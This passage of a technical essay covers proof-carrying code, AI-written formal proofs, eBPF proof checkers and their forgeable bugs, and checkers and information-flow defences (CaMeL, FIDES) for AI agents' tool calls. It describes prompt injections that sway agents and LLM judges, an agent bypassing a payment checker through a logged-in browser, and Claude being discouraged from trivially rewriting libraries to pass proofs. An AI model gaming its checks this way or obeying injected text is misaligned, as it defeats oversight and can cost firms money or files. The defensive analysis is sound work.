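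Claude proved statements of this kind for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. It uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which fuzzing would probably have missed because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Touchstone's proofs, for a much weaker property, took about ten bytes per instruction. No person could review proofs this long, and no one needs to, but a consumer who wants to check one will presumably wait longer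 than the 1 to 3 milliseconds that checking took in 1996.

The guarantee is limited because the model covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget and all their libraries built in. OpenNET notes that it excludes problems caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded at run time and malfunctioning hardware. Claude also failed on some targets, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove. Lim and colleagues say that the number of tokens used to generate proofs, among other things, still needs to come down.

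Their main objection is that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the proof covers only that sequence. They give the example of a library that reads data in chunks. Its harness opens a stream on the test input, reads up to 64 bytes from it once and closes it, which is safe for an input of any length. But the library also lets a program read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, and the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The harness never makes a second read, so its proof is correct even though the library has this bug.

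Lim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. They want harnesses that cover every legal sequence of calls, and have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges. But they say these are also harder to prove, because the prover has to reason about arbitrarily long sequences and the state that builds up during them. So finding proofs is still a problem, even if it has become much easier for narrow claims. Some broader claims can already be proved. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

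Also, most people's computers don't use RISC-V. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 worked on the more common x86 processors, together with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of such a program. They used leading AI models with guidance from human experts, starting in mid-September 2026 and announcing the result on 30 October.

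Proofs about a realistic machine can be much harder. Before a program's own code begins, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler C library in the RISC-V study. Its routine for comparing text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library. The theorem assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. Under these assumptions, every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but a run may still crash during start-up.

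### Delay and refusal

The firm with the office assistant could let any model look for proofs, including the assistant itself or a service run by a stranger. A faulty or malicious prover can waste time, but a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false claim.

The main constraint is time. A library stays in use for years, so a few weeks of proof search may be worthwhile, while a supplier payment might be able to wait a minute. Many claims about single tool calls are easy enough to prove in that time. The firm's software can even check some itself, without receiving a proof, such as by adding 900 euros and a 10-euro fee to see whether they fit into the remaining budget.

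Proof search becomes a problem when the assistant proposes something with many steps, such as a script that goes through the shared folder and deletes certain files. The proof then needs a loop invariant, and the model may not find one in time. Every practical system needs a cut-off, and Kamran and colleagues' system stops after five attempts. The firm then doesn't know whether the script is dangerous or the prover just failed, so it has to refuse the script, which means some safe scripts will never run.

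Touchstone's treatment of bounds tests suggests a way to reduce such refusals. The assistant can put a test directly before each deletion, so that the script deletes a file only if it is on an approved list. The proof then doesn't have to establish in advance that every file the script reaches is on the list. The script may skip some files, but the firm can let it run.

An agent that has to produce proofs may also choose actions because they are easy to prove safe. Anthropic and Theorem had to discourage Claude from rewriting a library so that it trivially couldn't crash. They penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change. The office assistant could take a similar shortcut by proposing a script that deletes nothing, which would be easy to prove safe.

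## What the checker must get right

A consumer that accepts proofs from anyone, including a language model manipulated into following an attacker's instructions, relies entirely on its own software to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Attackers can often get a copy of that software and search it for mistakes for as long as they like.

### What the original scheme trusted

In Necula and Lee's scheme, the consumer has to trust more than the proof checker:

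- The verification-condition generator must compute a formula that really implies safety.
- The proof rules must be true of the machine.
- The checker must accept only correct applications of these rules.
- The description of the machine must match the real processor. It isn't a separate document, because the generator's code for each instruction contains it.

The checker was about five pages long, but the generator grew as the method moved to full programming languages. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the generator in one system for Java programs had 23,000 lines of C. If the generator has a bug, the producer may prove the wrong formula and the consumer will check it, and neither will notice. Researchers had proved on paper that rules like those in the generator were sound, but sometimes only for simplified versions of the systems people ran.

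Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, compared the amount of code that a consumer has to trust in different systems:

| System | Trusted lines |
|---|---|
| Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| SpecialJ, which uses proof-carrying code for Java | 36,000 |
| Their own checker, including its description of the processor | 2,668 |

Appel and colleagues also report that the first web browsers to run Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have about twelve such bugs and the smallest system about one. Line count is a crude measure, as they admit, but it does indicate how much a person would have to read.

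### Proving the rules from the machine

The smallest system in the table uses foundational proof-carrying code. The consumer defines only what the processor does and what counts as safe, and the producer has to prove everything else from those definitions and basic mathematics.

In Appel's version, r gives the contents of each register and m the contents of each memory address. The notation (r, m) ↦ (r′, m′) means that one instruction takes the machine from the first state to the second. For an instruction that loads the word at address r(j) + c into register i, this requires

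r′(i) = m(r(j) + c) ∧ readable(r(j) + c) ∧ (∀x ≠ i. r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m.

The condition readable(r(j) + c) comes from the safety policy, and the rest describes the processor. If the address isn't readable, the machine has no next state and is stuck. A state is safe if the machine can never get stuck from there:

safe-state(r, m) = ∀r′, m′. (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′) ⇒ ∃r″, m″. (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″),

where ↦* stands for any number of steps. A program is safe if starting it always gives a safe state, wherever in memory the consumer has loaded it.

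Necula and Lee proved once, on paper, that their formula implies this kind of safety. In Appel's approach, the producer proves safety directly for each program, so the consumer doesn't need software to generate the formula. Typing rules still help the producer find the proof, but the producer must prove them as lemmas. For example, under one of Necula's rules, if x is the address of a pair, then the word at x has the pair's first type and the next word has the second. Appel defines a type as a set of values, and the rule then follows from the definition of a pair. A producer with a new programming language can send new types and rules with their proofs, without changing the consumer's software.

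Of the 2,668 trusted lines, 803 are the C program that checks proofs. The other 1,865 are the specification, and most of those describe the instructions of the Sparc processor. A perfect checker is no help if the definition of the load instruction is wrong, so Appel and colleagues consider the most important link to the real world to be whether the proved theorem is meaningful. Their description covers only part of the instruction set. Omitting an instruction is inconvenient but not dangerous, because any omitted instruction counts as illegal.

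The checker's designers even considered the possibility that an attacker had rigged the C compiler to insert a back door into the checker. The compiled checker has about 3,900 instructions, few enough for a very patient person to compare them with the source code.

Such a small trusted base makes proofs much harder to construct. By 2001, the project had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, and the researchers had been held up for more than a year by the problem of defining types for data that a program can modify. Their checker took 9.4 seconds to check a sample proof of 287,285 lines, which established lemmas for later use with real programs. The comparison with Java also slightly favors the checker, because the figures for Java include software needed to run a complete language.

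Another option is to keep the generator and prove it correct. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a general-purpose generator, and tried it on a simple assembly language. The consumer then relies on Isabelle instead of an unverified generator.

### The 800-byte buffer

The Linux kernel now has the packet-filter problem on a much larger scale. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel for purposes such as networking and security monitoring. Before the kernel runs a program, a verifier follows its possible paths and rejects it unless every memory access is safe. For each register, the verifier tracks the range of possible values and which bits are known. It keeps no general record of how values in different registers are related, so it rejects some safe programs.

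*Keel* gives the example of a program that writes two stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress) one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

Each call writes at most the number of bytes given by its third argument, and returns the number it wrote or a negative error code. If the first call writes `usize` bytes, the second starts at byte `usize` and may write up to `800 - usize` more, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the two values separately, and only as ranges from 0 to 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

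When the BPF verifier rejects correct code, the programmer has to rewrite it until the verifier accepts it. A more sophisticated verifier would accept more programs, but it would also put more complicated code where mistakes are dangerous. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) note in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* that bugs in the existing verifier have already been listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

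### Proofs on demand

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Sun and Su (2025) presented in *Prove It to the Kernel*, leaves the verifier in place and asks for a proof only when one of its checks fails. It works as follows:

1. The verifier goes back over the instructions that led to the failed check. It builds an exact formula P for the path the program took and a formula C for the safety condition.
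2. It pauses and sends P ∧ ¬C, meaning "the path is taken and the check fails", to user space, where ordinary programs run outside the kernel.
3. An SMT solver in user space tries to show that this can't happen, and returns a proof if it succeeds.
4. The kernel checks the proof, and the verifier continues with the new information.

For the buffer, leaving out some conversions between number formats, the formula is

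0 ≤ usize ≤ 800 ∧ usize + (800 − usize) > 800.

The two occurrences of usize cancel, which leaves 800 > 800, so no value satisfies the formula. The actual proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which deal only with the conversions.

Sun (2025) submitted the first part of the framework to the Linux developers on 6 November 2025, under the title *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. With it, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and checking the largest took about three seconds. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but only the checker, which has about 5,000, needs to be trusted.

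Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF, replied that this was "not a review yet" and that many of the failures he had looked at were similar. Sun answered that the 512 programs came from a set of 1,588 files after near-duplicates were removed, and that some shared the same source code but were compiled with different settings. The 79% success rate may therefore not hold for a more varied set. A year later, the framework still appears to be a set of patches outside the standard kernel, since the tests in *Keel* ran on a pre-release of Linux 6.19 with the patches added.

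Proof-Carrying BPF, a related project from 2026, is closer to the original scheme. Its compiler contains a copy of the verifier, uses it to identify in advance which checks will fail, and ships the proofs with the program, so the kernel doesn't have to wait for a solver.

Other projects use certificates for the whole safety argument. ExoBPF tried this with general proofs, but the proofs were very large and the project ended. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) asks programmers to annotate their code, and a small checker then examines the compiled program. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes a restricted certificate language with a fixed set of reasoning steps. Fink's prototype so far handles only some eBPF programs, and he says a central problem is defining a safety policy that can keep up with a changing kernel.

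### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

Sun had argued that BCF's checker would be easy to maintain, because a reader can understand each of its 50 rules separately. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte tested this when they set out to write a formal specification of the checker. In *Keel*, they report 13 bugs, or about one for every 400 lines:

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing verification of a step | 1 | the checker accepts whatever equation the certificate states |
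| False proof rules | 6 | a rule ignores the possibility of wrap-around |
| Missing checks on a rule's inputs | 4 | a rule accepts the wrong kind of expression |
| Memory errors | 2 | the checker writes past the end of an array |

The first bug was easy to miss because legitimate proofs routinely used the unverified steps. These steps made up 7.2% of all steps in one set of 361 program files, and one occurs in the proof about the 800-byte buffer. Their conclusions in legitimate proofs were presumably correct, so tests with real proofs would not have revealed the problem.

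One of the false rules simplifies comparisons between products. It assumes that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves its direction. This is true of ordinary whole numbers, but signed 8-bit numbers only go up to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. Cai and colleagues found the bug when they tried to prove the rule correct and the proof failed. Necula and Lee had put a condition on their subtraction rule for a similar reason in 1996.

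A single false rule can undermine the whole checker, since anything follows from a contradiction. The researchers used such bugs to forge certificates, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted them. An attacker could have used a forgery to get an unsafe program past a safety check. The practical danger was limited, because Sun's patches make the framework available only to privileged users and ordinary Linux systems apparently don't include it. Still, the verifier had rejected unsafe programs at these points before, so adding the proof checker made the kernel less secure in this respect.

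### A checker with its own proof

Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, also named Keel, which reads the same certificates. They first described the checker as a program in Lean and proved it sound. The proof uses the invariant that every conclusion reached so far follows from P ∧ ¬C. This is true at the start, when there are no conclusions, and they proved that each of the 50 rules preserves it. A certificate passes only if its last conclusion is "false". If "false" follows from P ∧ ¬C, no values can satisfy P ∧ ¬C, so the check can't fail on that path.

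The kernel can't run Lean programs, so they also wrote a C version of about 6,600 lines. They proved that it accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does, and that it has no memory errors, even when a memory request fails. The proofs connecting the two versions, including those about running time, come to about 65,000 lines. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker and the proofs, and Lean checked every proof.

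Even a sound checker is dangerous if a certificate can keep it running indefinitely. Suppose a certificate defines t₁ as x + x, t₂ as t₁ + t₁, and so on. After 40 short lines, t₄₀ stands for a sum of about a trillion x's, and a checker that writes it out in full will run out of time or memory. Keel starts with a time budget and a memory budget, each proportional to the size of the input. Before it runs a loop or grants a memory request, it deducts the time or memory needed, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. Cai and colleagues proved that Keel always finishes within limits that grow linearly with the input.

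In tests with 1,588 program files, a kernel with Keel and a kernel with BCF's checker loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the other 362. Among 1,891 separate certificates, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 more valid ones, and no check ran out of budget. Keel also rejected the forgeries, and it didn't crash, hang or leak memory on 64 million certificates that the researchers made by altering existing ones.

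Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall as the other checker. Both checkers took 12 to 13 microseconds on most certificates. For the slowest 1.4%, the median fell from 110 to 55 microseconds with Keel, mainly because it stores each expression once and can compare two expressions by comparing their positions in memory. Keel used more memory, with a median peak of 13 kilobytes instead of 10.

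The trusted computing base is still large. It includes the C compiler, the definitions in the theorems, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and Lean itself. In a discussion among Lean users, Floris van Doorn (2025) roughly estimated Lean's core at 20,000 lines, though independent checkers for Lean proofs have 6,000 to 8,000.

It also includes the eBPF verifier, which plays the role of Necula and Lee's generator because it constructs P and C. If the verifier leaves out an instruction that affects the buffer's address, Keel may correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) describe four years of work checking the part of the verifier that tracks possible values. They found that some of its operations were unsound on their own, but that a later step corrected the results.

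### Requirements for checking an agent's actions

The firm with the office assistant needs a checker between the assistant and its tools. The experience with code suggests four requirements for it.

As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the checker itself must compute the statement to be proved, starting from the proposed action. Suppose 3,270 euros have already left the account and the assistant proposes `pay(supplier_account, 900)`, with a fee of up to 10 euros. The statement is then

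3,270 + 900 + 10 ≤ 5,000.

The checker must take the 900 from the request that will go to the bank, and the 3,270 from the firm's own records. The request must also not change after the check. If `supplier_account` is a name in an address book that the assistant can edit, the checker should replace it with the actual account number before the check and send that same number to the bank. Keel similarly copies each certificate into its own memory before examining it. Even then, the statement may be wrong about the outside world, for instance if the bank charges a 25-euro fee.

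The checker must also treat every certificate as hostile input. An honest assistant may have read a malicious email, so an attacker may in effect have written its certificate. BCF's checker worked on legitimate proofs, and Sun reported that testing tools had found no memory errors, but the checker failed on certificates that nobody would produce by accident. A firm should test its checker with damaged and deliberately misleading certificates, and keep the certificate format simple so there are few unusual cases to test.

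The checker must also limit its own work and refuse the action when it reaches a limit. If software lets a payment through when the checker takes too long, attackers can get a bad payment through by submitting a certificate that is slow to check. Even with refusal, someone who can flood the checker with difficult certificates can delay the supplier payments. Separate limits for each request and each agent would reduce that problem.

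Finally, the assistant must have no way around the checker. A program enters Linux's eBPF system through a system call, where the kernel can examine it. But an agent may have many ways to achieve the same effect. If the assistant can use a browser that is logged in to the bank, even a perfect check on the `pay` tool won't stop it from making a transfer on the bank's website. The checker's side should therefore hold the passwords, and general tools such as browsers and command lines need their own restrictions.

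### A language model as judge

A firm might prefer to have a second language model read each proposed action and decide whether to allow it. This approach needs no formal specification, and the model might flag an odd invoice or identify a file named "notes2" as an unfinished budget.

This kind of checker can easily meet two of the requirements. Software can limit the length of the checker's input and output, which bounds its work, and can require its approval for every tool call, as with any other checker.

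Computing the statement is harder. Ordinary software can give the judge the exact tool call and the user's original instruction, so the assistant doesn't control the judge's input. But the judge still has to interpret "old drafts", and may interpret it differently the next time. Its approval therefore doesn't establish a fixed statement that the firm could examine later.

Hostile input is the most serious problem when a language model judges the assistant's actions. An action can contain a prompt injection that sways the judge. A proof checker isn't vulnerable to this because it only compares each step with a rule, so persuasive text in a certificate has no effect on the result. Hiding the assistant's explanations from the judge helps, but attackers may still control a file name or the reference line on an invoice.

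Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful request in 550, and its errors are independent. After 550 attempts, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Against a sound checker, the chance stays zero however often the attacker tries. BCF's checker wasn't sound, and a forgery that works once against an unsound checker will work every time. But its developers can correct a false rule and prove the correction, as Cai and colleagues did for the rule about products. Nobody has a comparable way to prove that a language model will resist every misleading invoice.

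The firm can still use a judge safely if the judge can refuse an action but cannot overrule the checker. A payment then needs approval from both. An attacker who deceives the judge can get only what the policy permits, such as a payment to an approved supplier within the budget. A judge that is too strict may block a legitimate invoice, which someone at the firm will have to resolve.

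## Types as lightweight certificates

Some guarantees don't need a general proof. Typed assembly language uses only type annotations, and the consumer's checker works out the rest. Java and web browsers rely on the same idea, and several recent systems apply a version of it to agents.

### Checking a jump

Morrisett explains the method with his toy assembly language, whose machine gets stuck if it jumps to a number instead of a label. The following program multiplies r1 by r2, leaves the result in r3 and returns to the address in r4. The instruction `if r1 jump done` jumps when r1 is 0.

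```
prod:  r3 := 0            ; the total starts at 0
       jump loop
loop:  if r1 jump done    ; nothing left to add
       r3 := r2 + r3      ; add r2 to the total
       r1 := r1 + -1      ; one addition fewer to go
       jump loop
done:  jump r4            ; back to the caller
```

All three labels have the same annotation: r1, r2 and r3 hold integers (type int), and r4 holds a label (a code type). A code type lists the register types that the code at that label requires. A jump passes the check only if the current register types match the ones the target requires.

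To check the block at `loop`, the checker starts with the types in the annotation and goes through the lines in order:

| Line | What the checker requires |
|---|---|
| `if r1 jump done` | r1 is an int, and the current types match those at `done` |
| `r3 := r2 + r3` | r2 and r3 are ints, so r3 remains an int |
| `r1 := r1 + -1` | r1 is an int and remains one |
| `jump loop` | the current types match those at `loop` |

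The block passes, and so does `jump r4`, because r4 has a code type. If the last line of the program were `jump r1`, the checker would reject it, because r1 is an int and no rule permits a jump to an int.

The checker also catches less obvious mistakes. Suppose the first line were `r3 := done`. Putting a label in a register is legal, and `loop` is a label, but the block at `loop` requires an int in r3, so the checker rejects the first `jump loop`. Without this check, the machine could get stuck two lines later because it can't add r2 to a label.

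While checking one block, the checker assumes the annotations on the other blocks are correct. This is safe because it checks every block against its own annotation. The annotation on `loop` serves the same purpose as a loop invariant in proof-carrying code, but the producer only has to list types.

A compiler can use types to guarantee that a procedure preserves a value its caller has stored in a register. Suppose a procedure must accept a value of any type α in register r5, and must have a value of the same type α in r5 when it returns. The procedure has no way to create a value of an unknown type, so if it returns, r5 must contain the original value.

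The soundness theorem states what the check achieves. Writing ⊢ M for "the machine state M is well typed", it says:

If ⊢ M, then there is a state M′ such that M ↦ M′ and ⊢ M′.

A well-typed machine can always take another step and is still well typed afterwards, so it never gets stuck. Morrisett proves this once, by going through each kind of instruction, and after that each new program needs only a type check.

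Controlling jumps also helps enforce other rules. A consumer might put a test in front of a dangerous operation, such as reading a file. As Morrisett points out, a malicious program that can jump anywhere could skip the test.

### Carrying types through a compiler

The annotations are easy to produce because the compiler only has to preserve the source program's types as it translates. Java or ML programmers have already done the harder work of changing the source until it passes the type check, which Morrisett regards as a form of interactive theorem proving.

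Morrisett and colleagues showed how to do this for System F, a small language in which one function can work on values of many types. Their compiler has five passes:

1. The first pass makes the order of evaluation explicit. For example, (2 + 3) − (7 × 5) becomes x = 2 + 3, then y = 7 × 5, then z = x − y. Functions no longer return, but instead pass their result to another function that represents the rest of the program.
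2. A function may use variables defined outside it. The second pass packs these into a record that travels with the function, and gives the record a type that prevents other code from looking inside.
3. The third pass moves all functions to the top level of the program.
4. The fourth pass replaces each step that builds a data structure with instructions that reserve memory and fill it in. The types record which parts are already filled.
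5. The last pass assigns variables to registers and generates the assembly code.

Each pass turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program, so the final assembly code is well typed. Optimisation passes can be added between them, as long as they also preserve types.

### What types leave out

In the toy language, the checker can reconstruct the whole proof from type annotations on the labels alone. These annotations can still get large, so TALx86 lets the producer omit them on labels that the program reaches only by jumping forward.

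Simple types are limited because they describe each value separately and include little information about how values are related. For example, the type "int" doesn't show whether an index is within an array's bounds. TALx86 therefore tests the index at every access, and an optimiser can't remove unnecessary tests the way Touchstone does.

The TALx86 checker also rejects some safe programs. In an example from Morrisett and colleagues, two registers point to the same newly allocated memory. The program fills in a field through one register and reads it through the other. The checker doesn't track that the two addresses are equal, so it treats the field as still empty and rejects the program.

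Richer types can recover some of this. Morrisett describes a system in which a type can record that one register holds the length of the array in another, and the checker can then reason about simple inequalities. For arbitrary conditions, the producer would have to supply a proof, as in proof-carrying code. The firm's budget is such a condition because it relates a payment's amount to the money already spent.

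### Java and WebAssembly

Java programs are distributed as bytecode, a compact language for an idealised machine that keeps intermediate results on a stack. A compiled method can include a table of stack map frames, each of which gives the types of the local variables and stack values at one position in the code. The verifier uses these frames to type-check the method.

WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers run, works similarly. According to WebAssembly's *Conventions*, a part of its official specification, only a module that passes validation can be instantiated, and a type system defines what is valid. The rule for the instruction `i32.add`, for instance, is

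i32 i32 → i32.

WebAssembly's `i32.add` instruction takes two 32-bit integers from the stack and puts one back, so code that uses it to add an integer to a floating-point number is invalid. WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm* describes how to check instructions in a single pass, which lets a browser validate code as it decodes it.

Both languages must be translated further, into machine code, to run fast. Morrisett and colleagues warn that Java's translation happens after verification, so a bug in the compiler that does it can create a security hole that the verifier can't detect. Typed assembly language avoids most of this risk because the check comes later, on code much closer to what the processor runs.

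### From well-formed calls to harmless ones

Agents' tools already have simple types. A description of `pay` might require an account number and a positive amount, and software can restrict the model to calls of this form. This prevents the model from putting arbitrary text in either field, but it doesn't prevent a payment to an attacker, because the attacker's account number also has a valid form.

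To tell the two account numbers apart, the checker needs to know where each one came from. Information-flow control provides this by attaching a label to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two sorts of label:

- An integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Anything computed from a mixture of the two is U.
- A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Cara another, then only Ben may read a summary of both.

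A policy then specifies the labels that each tool accepts, just as typed assembly code specifies the register types that each jump target accepts. For example, a payment might require a trusted account number, and an email might require that every recipient be allowed to read its contents.

Language models make this difficult because any part of the input might influence any part of the output. The safe assumption is that the output is untrusted if any of the input was. Under that assumption, an assistant that reads a single outside email could not then pay anyone.

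### CaMeL and FIDES

In Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a planning model chooses the tool calls but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools.

CaMeL (2025) builds on this pattern. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the planning model turns the user's request into a Python program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. When the program needs information from an email, it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. CaMeL runs the program, labels each value with its source, and checks these labels, called capabilities, before every tool call.

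For the office assistant, a hypothetical program of this kind could be:

```
for s in approved_suppliers():
    amount = ask_quarantined("Total of this month's invoice, or 0", s.name, emails)
    if amount > 0:
        pay(s.account, amount)
```

The value of `s.account` comes from the firm's register, so its label is T. The amount comes from an email, so its label is U. Suppose the policy for `pay` requires a trusted account but accepts an untrusted amount that fits the remaining budget. The program can then pay any supplier in the register until the budget runs out. The planted account number cannot reach the payment tool, even if the quarantined model treats everything in the malicious email as true.

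Now suppose the planning model had carelessly written this instead:

```
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should the firm pay?", emails)
pay(account, 900)
```

The value of `account` has the label U, so the check fails and no money moves. The planted text could still do some damage in the first program. It might cause the quarantined model to output 1,900 euros for a 900-euro invoice, and the firm would then overpay a genuine supplier.

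FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, has a planner that chooses one step at a time, so it doesn't require a complete program in advance. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES inserts the contents and checks their label just before the call.

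Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label. Or it can send a quarantined model a query with a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no leaves very little room for a planted instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it. A second query extracts the date and time into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

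Neither system tracks every influence. FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to a forbidden place, so somebody who watches which tools it calls might still learn something. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a similar gap in CaMeL. If a program skips a branch, CaMeL doesn't relabel the variables that the branch would have changed, even though their unchanged values reveal that the condition was false. Leaking a single bit this way is unremarkable in the field. The paper also criticises both systems' built-in split between two models as too rigid.

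When several agents work together, the separation inside each one doesn't help if messages between them lose their labels. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker plants an instruction in a database, one agent passes it on, and an email agent's planning model reads it as part of its own instructions.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts everything into one conversation. The table gives their results from May 2025 with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

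| Planner | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, but FIDES with checks completed only 50% of the tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected planner. FIDES did about 8% better than the basic planner when both used checks, and this lead grew to 16% with o1, a stronger model at the time.

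The zeros depend on the labels being right. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real firm has no such list of attacks. If it trusts a field that an attacker can write to, the checks won't stop attacks through that field.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss of completed tasks. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which seems plausible since GPT-4o and o1 are long out of date. Other researchers are trying to make the labels less strict. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that lets agents process untrusted data and blocks that data only at particularly dangerous points.

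But even a better model couldn't complete every useful task under this policy, since some require acting on untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES has read the file, the policy stops it from scheduling a payment, as intended.

The office assistant would have the same trouble with a new supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice. It would also refuse to pay an existing supplier at a new bank if the only notice of the change came by email, because genuine and fraudulent notices would have the same label. Someone at the firm would have to confirm the new number and add it to the register.

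Clearing out the shared folder is a little easier. If the assistant has to read a file to decide whether it is an old draft, the decision depends on text that anyone with access may have written. The firm could let a quarantined model read one file at a time and answer only yes or no. An instruction planted in a file could then cause that file to be wrongly deleted or kept, but couldn't affect the others.

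### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks labels as the program runs, so it might stop after two of the four payments. In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer argues for checking the whole program before it runs, and compares this to Java bytecode verification. The agent submits a workflow as structured data, and other software carries it out only after a checker has examined it.

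One of Meijer's rules forbids data returned by `fetch_email` from reaching the body of a message to an outside address. Existing program analysis tools can look for such a path. The firm could use a similar rule to keep account numbers in emails from reaching `pay`. Meijer says that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness, though he sees signs that writing the plan as code helps models reason. He adds that some checks will still have to happen while the program runs, as with array indices in Java.

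AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article about a talk by Meijer, includes a small example in Lean. In it, a plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. The property "no deletion" has a rule for finishing and a rule for reading but none for deleting, so a plan that contains a deletion can't have a proof of that property.

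The rule for reading a file requires that the rest of the plan contain no deletions, whatever the file contains. This includes files with a prompt injection, so the checker doesn't need to recognise the injection. In another talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes using automatic solvers to check plans against a firm's business rules.

Meijer also shows how a plan can satisfy a badly chosen requirement. A model asked to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` might submit a plan that deletes every text file, because that plan is shorter. The plan meets the requirement that both files be gone afterwards. It fails only if the specification also requires all other files to remain.

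The proof in the Lean example is about the plan, which a separate program, the interpreter, turns into real actions. As AI Engineer points out, an interpreter could secretly delete files while handling a read. The firm would then lose files even though its proof that the plan deletes nothing is still valid.

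## Certified compilation and what it means to preserve meaning

A proof about a plan is of little use if software executes the plan incorrectly. Similarly, a compiler bug can make the compiled program violate properties that a programmer proved about the source program. Certified compilation addresses this problem with a proof about the translation.

The property to prove in certified compilation is semantic preservation, which means that the compiled code behaves only in ways its source program allows. If the source program selects packets for port 80, so does the compiled filter. Safety is a different property, which a packet filter can satisfy even with the wrong port number.

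### CompCert's theorem

Leroy starts by defining a program's observable behaviour, which includes whether the program ends normally, runs forever or goes wrong, and every input and output operation it performs. A program goes wrong if it does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. CompCert's *Context and motivations* explains that running time and memory use don't count as observable behaviour, so the compiler may change them.

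Write S for the source program, T for the compiled program, and S ⇓ B for "S can have behaviour B". One could require S and T to have exactly the same behaviours, but that would forbid things compilers are supposed to do. C often lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, so S may allow several behaviours and T only one. And if S divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, so that T no longer goes wrong. Leroy therefore requires only

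S safe ⇒ (∀B. T ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B),

where "S safe" means that no possible behaviour of S goes wrong. CompCert's theorem covers every source program for which the compiler produces code instead of reporting an error.

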